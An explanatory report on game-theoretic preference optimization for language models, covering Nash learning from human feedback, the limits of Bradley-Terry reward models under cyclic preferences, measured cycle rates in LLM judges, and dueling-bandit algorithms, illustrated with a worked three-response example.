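# Game-theoretic online preference optimization: training language models on pairwise comparisons without a scalar reward

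## The preference game: what is compared and what counts as winning

Game-theoretic online preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models on pairwise comparisons, which are judgments that one response to a prompt is better than another. Such judgments are usually turned into a score for each response, and the model is trained to produce high-scoring text. The game-theoretic methods use no score. They set up a game in which two players answer the same prompts, and they search for a model that no competitor beats more than half the time. "Online" means that the compared responses come from the model as it trains, rather than from a data set collected beforehand. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed this way of training language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) had already worked out the game in *Contextual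 Dueling Bandits* for problems such as choosing between rankings of search results.

### Policies, and the usual way of training them

A language model receives a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$ one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns each token a probability given the text so far, and the product of these probabilities is the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of the whole response. For training, a language model is therefore a rule that assigns every prompt a probability distribution over responses. Such a rule is called a policy in reinforcement learning, and we write it as $\pi$ throughout.

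Preference training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A frozen copy of this starting model serves as the reference policy $\mu$. Trainers want the new policy to stay fairly close to $\mu$. Munos and colleagues give two reasons: a learned judge may be more accurate on the kind of text that $\mu$ produces, and $\mu$ may be a policy that people already know to be safe. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

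$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over prompts. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts weight on responses that $\mu$ rarely gives. If $\mu$ gives three responses equally often and $\pi$ always gives the first of them, the divergence is $\log 3$, about 1.1. If $\pi$ sometimes gives a response that $\mu$ never gives, it is infinite.

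Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Trainers use the pairs to fit a reward model $r(x, y)$, a network that returns one number per response, on the assumption that score differences determine the choices:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

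This is the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. Munos and colleagues compare the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The trainers then look for the policy that maximizes the expected reward minus $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized. They can't sum over all possible responses, so they use a policy gradient. They sample responses from the current policy, score them, and shift probability toward those that scored above a baseline. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much better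 than expected each token was. PPO also clips the objective, they write, so that changing a token's probability too far in a single update brings little further improvement. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

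RLHF is one part of what developers now do to a model after pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and describes its contribution as largely style and hard-to-quantify preferences. The preference game is an alternative to the reward model in this middle part, where there is no answer key and the only training signal is a comparison between responses.

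### The preference model and the win rate

A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. It can be a network that has learned from human choices, a general-purpose language model with a prompt asking which of two answers is better, or a pool of people. The theory requires one property of it, antisymmetry:

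$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = 1 - P(y' \succ y \mid x).$$

Antisymmetry requires that swapping the two responses turn a preference probability of 0.9 into 0.1, and that a response compared with itself get one half. It doesn't constrain how the comparison of A with B relates to the comparison of B with C. Any Bradley-Terry reward model satisfies antisymmetry, because $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$, so every reward model yields a preference model. Some preference models can't be derived from any reward model, which is the main motive for the game.

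Policies can compete in the same way as responses. Draw a prompt, draw one response from $\pi$ and one from $\pi'$, and ask the preference model which is better. The average result is the win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ P(y \succ y' \mid x) \big].$$

The win rate is an average over prompts as well as responses, so two policies with the same win rate can differ in how badly they do on their worst cases, as Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*.

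From here on, this report uses a small example with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The preference model gives $P(A \succ B) = 0.9$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.8$ and $P(C \succ A) = 0.7$, and the other win rates follow from antisymmetry. Each entry below is the win rate of the row response against the column response.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
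| **B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **C** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Horwitz and colleagues write the win rate as $\pi^\top \mathbf{P}\, \pi'$, where $\mathbf{P}$ is the table as a matrix and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two policies as vectors of probabilities.

The comparisons form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Someone with a fixed ranking of the three responses agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a population of such people the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.4, so the example assumes raters, or an automated judge, whose own comparisons are inconsistent. The probabilities are large to make the effects easy to see.

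### Playing for the worst case

If the opponent always answers A, the best reply is to always answer C, which wins 70% of the time. But a policy that always answers C loses to B 80% of the time, and one that always answers B loses to A 90% of the time. A policy trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's weakness and may well develop a new weakness of its own.

Munos and colleagues therefore define the goal by the worst case:

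$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The inner minimum selects the opponent that does best against a candidate $\pi$, and the outer maximum selects the candidate with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. The formula describes a two-player game, the preference game, in which each player picks a policy and receives as payoff that policy's win rate against the other player's policy. The two payoffs always add up to one.

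Let $v$ be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee against any opponent. Both players choose from the same set of policies under the same rules, so the second player can also guarantee $v$ by using the same policy, which limits the first player's guarantee to at most $1 - v$. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the most that one player can guarantee in a game of this kind equals the least to which the other can hold that player, provided both may randomize. So $v = 1 - v$, and the value of the game is one half. Some policy always attains this value if the number of responses is finite, as it is when their length is limited.

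Such a policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium and the policy is called a Nash policy. The argument does not assume that a best response exists or that the comparisons agree with any ranking.

The proviso about randomizing carries a lot of weight. In the example, a player who must commit to a single response can guarantee only 0.3, by choosing A; B guarantees 0.1 and C guarantees 0.2. Mixing lifts the guarantee to 0.5. The policy that does it gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/9 and C with probability 4/9. To check, take the win rate of each pure response against this mixture:

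$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \tfrac13 (0.5) + \tfrac29 (0.9) + \tfrac49 (0.3) = \tfrac12 \\
\text{B:}\quad & \tfrac13 (0.1) + \tfrac29 (0.5) + \tfrac49 (0.8) = \tfrac12 \\
\text{C:}\quad & \tfrac13 (0.7) + \tfrac29 (0.2) + \tfrac49 (0.5) = \tfrac12
\end{aligned}
$$

Three checks are enough because an opponent who mixes A, B and C gets a weighted average of these three numbers, which is also one half.

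C gets the largest share even though its one victory (0.7 over A) is the narrowest of the three. An opponent who plays A gains 0.4 over even odds against B and loses only 0.2 against C, so C must appear twice as often as B to remove the advantage of playing A. The same reasoning for the other two responses shows that, in any three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. The margins are 0.3 for B over C, 0.2 for C over A and 0.4 for A over B. Dividing by their sum, 0.9, gives weights of 1/3 for A, 2/9 for B and 4/9 for C.

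The guarantee is defensive, and in this example the Nash policy only ties with every opponent. Against an opponent who always answers B, it wins half the time, while a player who knew the opponent's habit would answer A and win 90% of the time. The Nash policy wins more than half the time only against opponents who sometimes give responses outside the equilibrium. If there were a fourth response D that lost to the other three, the Nash policy would beat anyone who sometimes gave D. Dudík and colleagues note that when one response beats all the others, the unique Nash policy is to give that response every time.

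With more than one prompt, the game splits into a separate game for each prompt, as long as the policy can answer each one independently of the rest. Combining the equilibria for the individual prompts then gives an equilibrium for the whole game. A real network may not meet this condition, because its parameters are shared and improving its answer to one prompt can change its answer to another. The argument that an equilibrium exists also requires a set of policies that contains all mixtures of its members. Swamy, Dann and colleagues make this assumption in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). It allows a player who would randomize between several policies to use one policy with the averaged probabilities instead. Language models already sample their responses, so randomizing requires no extra step. But a third network of the same size may not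 be able to reproduce the average of two networks' output distributions exactly, so the theorem does not guarantee that training an actual model can reach the equilibrium.

Dudík and colleagues call the Nash policy a von Neumann winner, Swamy and colleagues call it a minimax winner, and voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. The Dudík and Swamy papers also put payoffs on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes a tie worth 0 and the game zero-sum. A payoff $u$ on that scale corresponds to a win rate of $(u+1)/2$. Many methods for language models add a KL penalty for both players, which pulls the equilibrium toward the reference policy. The numbers above are for the game without this penalty.

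### Exploitability

Training yields an approximation, so one needs a measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium. The natural choice is the amount by which its worst opponent beats it:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is the exploitability of $\pi$. It is zero for a Nash policy and positive for every other policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses the second form, with the KL penalties included. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a duality gap, the sum of both players' shortfalls, which in a symmetric game is twice the exploitability.

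In the example, always answering A has an exploitability of 0.2, because C beats it 70% of the time. The figure is 0.3 for always answering C and 0.4 for always answering B. Giving all three responses equally often lowers the exploitability to about 0.067, because the best reply, A, wins only 56.7% of the time. A policy can therefore be some distance from the equilibrium probabilities and still be hard to exploit.

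For a real language model, nobody can compute the maximum over every possible policy, so experimenters play the model against a few opponents. The highest win rate that any of these opponents achieves against the model gives a lower bound on its exploitability. A model that beats all of them may still lose to an untested policy.

### What "without a scalar reward" means

The methods described here as training "without a scalar reward" still give the optimizer a single number for each response. Swamy and colleagues sample several outputs from the policy, compare them using a preference model, and use the share of comparisons that each output wins as its reward. Munos and colleagues use the preference probability minus one half in place of the reward in a policy gradient.

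In the preference game, a response's value depends on the opponent, whereas a reward model gives it the same score regardless of the alternatives. Response A has a value of 0.9 against an opponent who always answers B, 0.567 against one who gives all three responses equally often, 0.5 against the Nash policy and 0.3 against one who always answers C. When the opponent is the model in training or an earlier version of it, these values shift during training, and a response that was worth reinforcing at the start can become one to avoid.

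## When one score per response cannot represent the comparisons

A reward model scores all responses on a single scale. It cannot represent the cycle in the running example, because no three numbers satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. A trainer can still fit a reward model to such comparisons. The fit returns three ordinary-looking scores, and the error shows only when someone checks the model's predictions against the data.

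### Fitting scores to the running example

Suppose raters compare each of the three pairs equally often, and often enough for sampling error not to matter. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, the derivative of the log-probability of their choices with respect to each score is zero, which gives one condition per response:

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y').$$

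For each response, the fitted model must match the sum of its win probabilities against the other two. That sum is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 for A, 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 for B, and 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 for C. B and C therefore get the same score. A's lead $d$ over each of them must satisfy $2\sigma(d) = 1.2$, so $\sigma(d) = 0.6$ and $d = \ln 1.5$, about 0.41.

| Contest | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
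| A against B | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A against C | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B against C | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The totals are right and every single contest is wrong. The contest between A and C even has the wrong winner.

Maximizing the reward puts all the probability on A. With a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$. If the reference policy gives all three responses equally often and $\tau = 0.1$, A still gets 97%. Always answering A beats the uniform mixture that training started from, but it loses to C and is three times as exploitable as that mixture (0.2 against 0.067).

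### The scores depend on where the data came from

A's lead also depends on the assumption that the raters saw all pairs equally often. Munos and colleagues prove that when a policy $\pi$ writes both responses of every pair, the fitted model reproduces the average win rate against $\pi$ of every response that $\pi$ can produce. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank these responses by their average win rate against whichever policy generated the data. With balanced data, this is a ranking by plain average win rate, which voting theorists call Borda's rule.

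In the running example a change of data can put any of the three responses on top:

| Responses in the data | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.467 | A |
| 60% A, 20% B, 20% C | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.56 | C |
| 20% A, 20% B, 60% C | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.48 | B |
| 20% A, 60% B, 20% C | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.36 | A |
| The Nash policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | three-way tie |

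This affects training in rounds, where each round collects new comparisons from the current policy. The first reward model scores A highest, so the policy learns to answer mostly A. The next reward model, trained on data from that policy, scores C highest. Once the policy answers mostly C, the new data lead to a reward model that scores B highest, and then the sequence returns to A. If the policy reached the equilibrium mixture, the next reward model would give all three responses the same score.

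An ideal preference model doesn't have this problem, because its output for a pair doesn't depend on which policy wrote the two responses. Munos and colleagues conclude that trainers can keep a preference model from round to round and add new data to it, while a reward model needs refitting. They acknowledge that with finite data or an imperfect network, a preference model will also be more accurate on the kinds of responses it has seen often. The reward model's dependence on its data arises only if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. If Bradley-Terry holds exactly, any data set that covers all the responses yields the same score differences.

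### Consistent people, cyclic majorities

A cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent, although the win rates of the running example require raters who contradict themselves. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. With consistent raters, the three win rates around the cycle can't add up to more than 2, so if they are equal, each can be at most 2/3, as it is here. A reward model fitted to these votes gives all three responses the same score.

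Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, consider scores that only have to be higher for the majority's choice in each pair. They show that, if no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. It is enough to check triples, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses. The Bradley-Terry model is much stricter, because its scores must also give the odds in each pair. If A beats B at odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C at 4 to 1, then A has to beat C at 36 to 1.

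Liu and colleagues estimated how often cycles occur among three responses, which can be ranked in six ways. They drew the shares of people holding each ranking at random, uniformly over all combinations, and found a cycle in about 6% of draws. They also prove that at least one cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses $n$ grows. Their theorem assumes that three or more labelers each independently draw a strict ranking of all $n$ responses. Either all rankings are equally likely, or they follow the Luce model, in which each response $y_i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$ between two fixed positive bounds and a labeler fills the ranking from the top, picking each next response with probability proportional to its weight. In both cases, the probability of a cycle is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

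If three labelers each rank three responses and all rankings are equally likely, 12 of the $6^3 = 216$ possible combinations produce a cycle, which is 1 in 18. A list of 300 responses can be divided into 100 separate triples, each with an independent chance of a cycle, so the probability that none of them has one is $(17/18)^{100}$, about 0.3%.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, cite this theorem among the reasons for giving up pointwise rewards, but it is weaker support than it looks. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random labeler ranks $y_i$ above $y_j$ is $\lambda_i / (\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with scores $\log \lambda_i$. If the whole population voted on every pair, a reward model would therefore represent the result perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from polling a small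 panel while the list of responses grows, and under the Luce model the constants depend on the size of the panel. For a trainer who wants to please the population and treats the panel as a sample of it, such cycles are sampling error. The theorem also requires only one cycle somewhere in the list. With three labelers and equally likely rankings, the expected share of cyclic triples stays at 5.6% however long the list gets.

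### Measurements on people

Whether real preferences contain cycles is an empirical question. The best-known experiment on individuals is in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). It used a series of gambles, each with a slightly larger prize and a slightly smaller chance of winning than the one before. The subjects Tversky had selected for the experiment tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles but the better odds when comparing the first and last, which forms a cycle. Swamy and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against assuming a reward function at all.

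Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) disagree in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They reanalyzed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the data sets fit people who hold a consistent ranking at any given moment but change it between trials. Such a person's choices resemble those of a group whose members each have a consistent ranking, so the choice frequencies around a cycle may each exceed one half as long as they add up to no more than 2. On this view, much of the classic evidence shows that people change their rankings, but leaves open whether their preferences are ever inconsistent at one time. The distinction matters less for training than for psychology, because a preference model averages over each person's changing rankings as well as over people, and the average can contain a cycle either way.

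Preference data sets for language models are a poor place to look for cycles. A cycle can only appear if raters compare three responses to the same prompt in all three pairings, so a data set with one pair per prompt can't contain one. Pairs derived from a single rating per response can't form a cycle either, because the ratings put the responses in order. UltraFeedback, a common training set of 63,967 prompts with four responses each, has this limitation. According to Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4 rated each response on four aspects and gave it an overall score, and any one of these numbers orders the responses.

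### Measurements on language-model judges

Most of the measured rates come from language models acting as judges. These rates are relevant because many of the game-theoretic methods train on such judges' verdicts.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers. They picked four sets of three models, with the models in some sets far apart in quality and in others close together. For each instruction, they checked whether the judge's three verdicts formed a cycle. They showed the judge every pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used 30 documents from SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries, with eight summaries per document. Four judges compared every pair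 of summaries three times. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a data set of human preferences between long answers to questions, includes the same test for three judges. The table gives the share of tested cases that were cyclic. Gupta and Kumar's figures are for coherence, one of their four criteria.

| Study | Judge | Cyclic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
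| Gupta and Kumar | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% |
| | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% |
| | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

A judge who flipped a fair coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic. GPT-3.5-Turbo is close to that rate, and the other judges are well below it. All of these judges are now old models, but newer ones may not cycle less. Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 are more recent than GPT-4o and had higher rates.

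Gupta and Kumar stress that low average cycle rates hide problems with particular documents. On coherence, between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle, and across all criteria the figure went up to 67%. But eight summaries make 56 triples, so even cycles scattered at random would affect many documents. If 0.8% of triples were cyclic, random scatter would give about 36% of documents at least one cycle, close to the 33% observed for Llama-3.1-70B. Mistral-Small's cycles, however, are concentrated in a few documents. At its rate, random scatter would affect about 90% of documents, but only 50% had a cycle, and in one document 30% of all triples were cyclic.

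### Noise, position bias or real cycles

Position bias, a judge's tendency to favor whichever response it reads first (or second), can produce cycles that don't reflect preferences. If the judge always picks the first response and the pairs are shown as A–B, B–C and C–A, a cycle appears whatever the responses contain. Xu and colleagues found that with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, more than 96% of instructions had at least one comparison whose winner changed with the order. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than picking an order at random. But some cycles remained on instructions where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders for all three pairs, so position bias can't be the whole cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

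The other explanation is noise between responses of nearly equal quality. With GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was highest, 8.5%, for the three models closest in quality. Gupta and Kumar tried to repair the judges' rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles, but this did not consistently improve agreement with human rankings. They read this as a sign of sparse noise, although elsewhere they say that the clustering on certain documents is "not random noise". Both statements can be true if some documents have summaries that are hard to tell apart.

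Averaging over many prompts also removes most of the effect. Across 20 models and the whole instruction set, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the average win rates once they had balanced the order of the responses. The sizes of the win rates still did not fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time, so under Bradley-Terry GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. One score per model still seems to work well for ranking whole models, since Bradley-Terry scores from a full round-robin agreed slightly better with human rankings than win rates against one fixed opponent did.

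A cycle on one prompt matters in training even if it disappears in the average over all prompts, because a policy chooses its answer separately for each prompt. The cycle does little damage if its margins are small. If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 51% of the time, a policy that always gives the same one of them is exploitable by only 0.01. The rates in the table count cycles without measuring their margins, so they are a poor guide to how much a reward model loses.

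Some cycles have a cause that better measurement wouldn't remove. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, distinguish judges who are inconsistent about a single criterion from judges who merge several criteria into one verdict. In the second case, the criteria play the role of the voters in the Condorcet paradox. When Zhang and colleagues had the judge compare responses on each criterion separately, cycles became rarer but did not disappear. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows the merging effect without a judge, by treating metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on which of two models is better at each subject of an exam benchmark. It reports that cycles are widespread once accuracy and efficiency are both included, though it counts a subject as cyclic if any three models form a cycle under any three of six metrics. *Multiple latent orderings better predict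 language model preferences* (2026) extends the idea to a single model's repeated choices, and proposes that the model samples from several coherent orderings that look incoherent only in aggregate. Regenwetter and colleagues make the same argument about people.

### Misleading scores without a cycle

Even if cycles are negligible, a single score can still pick the wrong response. Suppose that X beats Y 55% of the time and Z 55% of the time, and that Y beats Z 95% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, and X beats both of its rivals. But X's average win rate is 55%, while Y's is 70% because Y beats Z so often. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks Y first and predicts that Y beats X 61% of the time. Reward maximization selects Y even though the raters prefer X. The Nash policy always answers X.

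Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that scores preserving the majority's order exist in this case, but the standard fit doesn't find them. Y is arguably the better answer, since it loses narrowly and wins by a wide margin, but choosing it on those grounds makes the result depend on how often Z appears in the data. If trainers stopped sampling Z, the same procedure would choose X.

Munos and colleagues also give an example where maximizing average reward and maximizing win rate lead to different policies, even though the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Three responses have scores 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$. Without constraints, always giving the second response is best by both measures. But suppose the policy must give the first response twice as often as the second. The highest average reward is then 0.73, from giving the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third.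 Always giving the third response also satisfies the constraint and has an average reward of only 0.69, yet it beats the mixture with probability 50/99, or about 50.5%. This happens because the average reward counts the second response's large lead in full, whereas a win rate can't rise above 1 however large the lead is. The margin is tiny and the constraint is artificial, but Munos and colleagues point out that a strong KL penalty toward a reference policy can impose much the same restriction.

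## Dueling bandits and the von Neumann winner

The preference game came out of research on search engines. A company that installs a search engine on its internal network may have to find the best of several ranking functions while employees are already using the engine. Employees can't put a number on the quality of a results page, but if the engine merges the results of two ranking functions into one list, the company can tell from their clicks which function they prefer. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) turned this into a general learning problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options and observes its payoff. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options and observes only which of them won.

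### Regret and the Interleaved Filter

Experiments have a price here, because employees have to use the results. Suppose there is a best option $y^*$, and let $y_t$ and $y_t'$ be the options that the learner compares in round $t$. Yue and colleagues charge the learner

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \big(P(y^* \succ y_t) - \tfrac12\big) + \big(P(y^* \succ y_t') - \tfrac12\big) \Big].$$

This is the strong regret. Their weak regret counts only the smaller of the two terms in each round. Strong regret stops growing only when the learner compares $y^*$ with itself, which yields no information, so the learner has to decide when it has seen enough comparisons to stop exploring.

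Their algorithm, the Interleaved Filter, needs to know the number of rounds $T$ in advance. Its more efficient version works as follows:

1. Pick a random option as the candidate.
2. Compare the candidate with each remaining option in turn, and record its share of wins against each. After $n$ comparisons with an option, put a confidence interval of half-width $\sqrt{\ln(TK^2)/n}$ around that share.
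3. If an interval lies entirely above one half, drop the option that the candidate has beaten.
4. If an interval lies entirely below one half, drop the candidate and promote the option that beat it. Also drop every option that was behind the old candidate, even if its interval still includes one half. Start the counts again.
5. When only the candidate remains, compare it with itself until the rounds run out.

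The expected regret is at most of order $(K/\varepsilon)\log T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the best option's margin over the second best. Telling these two apart takes on the order of $\log T/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, but each adds only about $\varepsilon$ to the regret. Yue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

The proof assumes a strict ranking of the options and two conditions on the margins between them. If X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X's margin over Z must be at least as large as each of the other two margins and no larger than their sum. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy both conditions. The original dueling bandit thus removed the numerical reward from the feedback but still required the options to have a ranking.

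The running example has no such ranking, so the algorithm settles on whichever option beats the one it happened to draw first. With 10,000 rounds, it needs about 70 comparisons to establish that A beats B, 130 for B over C and 290 for C over A. If it starts with B, A replaces B after about 70 comparisons with each rival. C is behind B at that point, so the algorithm eliminates C too and keeps A for the rest of the run, although C beats A 70% of the time. If it starts with C, it typically ends with B, and if it starts with A, it ends with C.

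### Without a Condorcet winner

Later algorithms required less structure. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) lists many that assume only a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. One of these, Relative Upper Confidence Bound, keeps track of a confidence interval for the probability that each option beats each rival. An option could still be the Condorcet winner if its intervals against all rivals reach above one half. In each round, the algorithm picks one such option at random and compares it with the rival that has the highest upper confidence bound on the probability of beating it. In the running example, enough comparisons of every pair would rule out all three options.

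The regret formula is also undefined, because it refers to a $y^*$ that doesn't exist. If we used A as $y^*$, a learner that always compared C with itself would have a regret of −0.4 per round and would appear to do better than the optimum.

How often a Condorcet winner exists depends on the options. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite strong evidence that most political elections have one, as well as simulations with 15 voters in which the chance of one fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with 50. Dudík and colleagues sampled sets of ranking functions from a collection of 136, simulated users' clicks, and found that Condorcet winners quickly became rarer as the sets grew.

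Two older voting rules always produce a winner or a tie. The Copeland winner is the option that wins the most pairwise contests. The Borda winner has the highest average win rate. The table shows both winners for the running example, along with the von Neumann winner, or Nash policy. The last column shows the results when the options also include an exact copy of C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Result | Result with a copy of C |
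|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland (contests won) | 1 | 1 | 1 | three-way tie | B |
| Borda (average win rate) | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.467 | A | B |
| Von Neumann (probability) | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | the mixture | same mixture; C and its copy share 4/9 |

Adding the copy doesn't change raters' preferences, but it makes B the winner under Copeland and Borda because B now has two easy opponents. Dudík and colleagues consider this a serious flaw when the options are policies, since a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically. The same problem arises with language model responses, many of which differ by a comma or a synonym.

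The rules can also disagree when no option is copied. Dudík and colleagues construct an example with five options in which the fourth is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, but the von Neumann winner mixes the first three equally and gives the fourth zero probability. The fourth option beats the second and third 60% of the time but loses to the first 75% of the time, so it wins only about 48% of the time against the mixture. Such cases seem to be rare. In over 99.9% of the preference tables they sampled from the search data, the von Neumann winner gave positive probability to at least one Copeland winner. It usually consisted of one or three options, and never more than five in over a million tables.

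### Dudík and colleagues' change to the problem

Dudík and colleagues made two changes. They let the learner see a context, such as information about the user or the query, before choosing, and they treated whole policies as the options, where a policy $\pi$ picks the action $\pi(x)$ in context $x$. They also replaced the fixed $y^*$ with whichever policy $\pi$ would have done best in hindsight. Converted to win rates, their regret is

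$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \big(P(\pi(x_t) \succ y_t \mid x_t) - \tfrac12\big) + \big(P(\pi(x_t) \succ y_t' \mid x_t) - \tfrac12\big) \Big].$$

In the running example, a learner that always compares C with itself now incurs a regret of 0.6 per round, because B would have beaten each of its choices 80% of the time. If the learner draws both choices from the Nash policy, no fixed alternative has an expected advantage over them.

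*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) instead scores each choice by how well it does against the von Neumann winner. This test is weaker when preferences stay fixed. A, B and C all tie with the von Neumann winner, so a learner that always played B would have zero regret, even though A beats B 90% of the time.

To find the von Neumann winner, Dudík and colleagues let two copies of a no-regret algorithm play each other, a method known as sparring. An algorithm has no regret if, as the number of rounds grows, its average payoff approaches or exceeds that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. After each duel, one copy receives the outcome as its reward and the other receives the negative of that reward.

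Sparring works because each copy does almost as well as its best fixed choice would have. Suppose each copy's average win rate is within $r$ of the rate for its best fixed choice. Some option wins at least half the time against the second copy's average play, so the first copy must have won at least $\tfrac12 - r$ of the duels. The second copy therefore won at most $\tfrac12 + r$, and its best fixed choice would have won at most $\tfrac12 + 2r$. No option can beat the first copy's average play more often than that, so the exploitability of that play is at most $2r$. With the bandit algorithm that Dudík and colleagues use, $r$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{K \ln|\Pi| / T}$ for a class of $|\Pi|$ policies. Swamy and colleagues later showed that a single learner suffices.

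The basic version stores a weight for every policy, which is impractical for large policy classes. Dudík and colleagues give two other algorithms that avoid this by calling a standard classification method to find the best policy for a given set of losses. The time and memory these algorithms need grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies, provided that the classification method finds the exact best policy.

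### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had found the same mixture decades earlier. Germain Kreweras described a version in 1965. Fishburn's *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984) independently proposed drawing the winner from a lottery that society likes at least as much as any other lottery over the alternatives. Dudík and colleagues cite neither. Brandl and colleagues list further rediscoveries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists.

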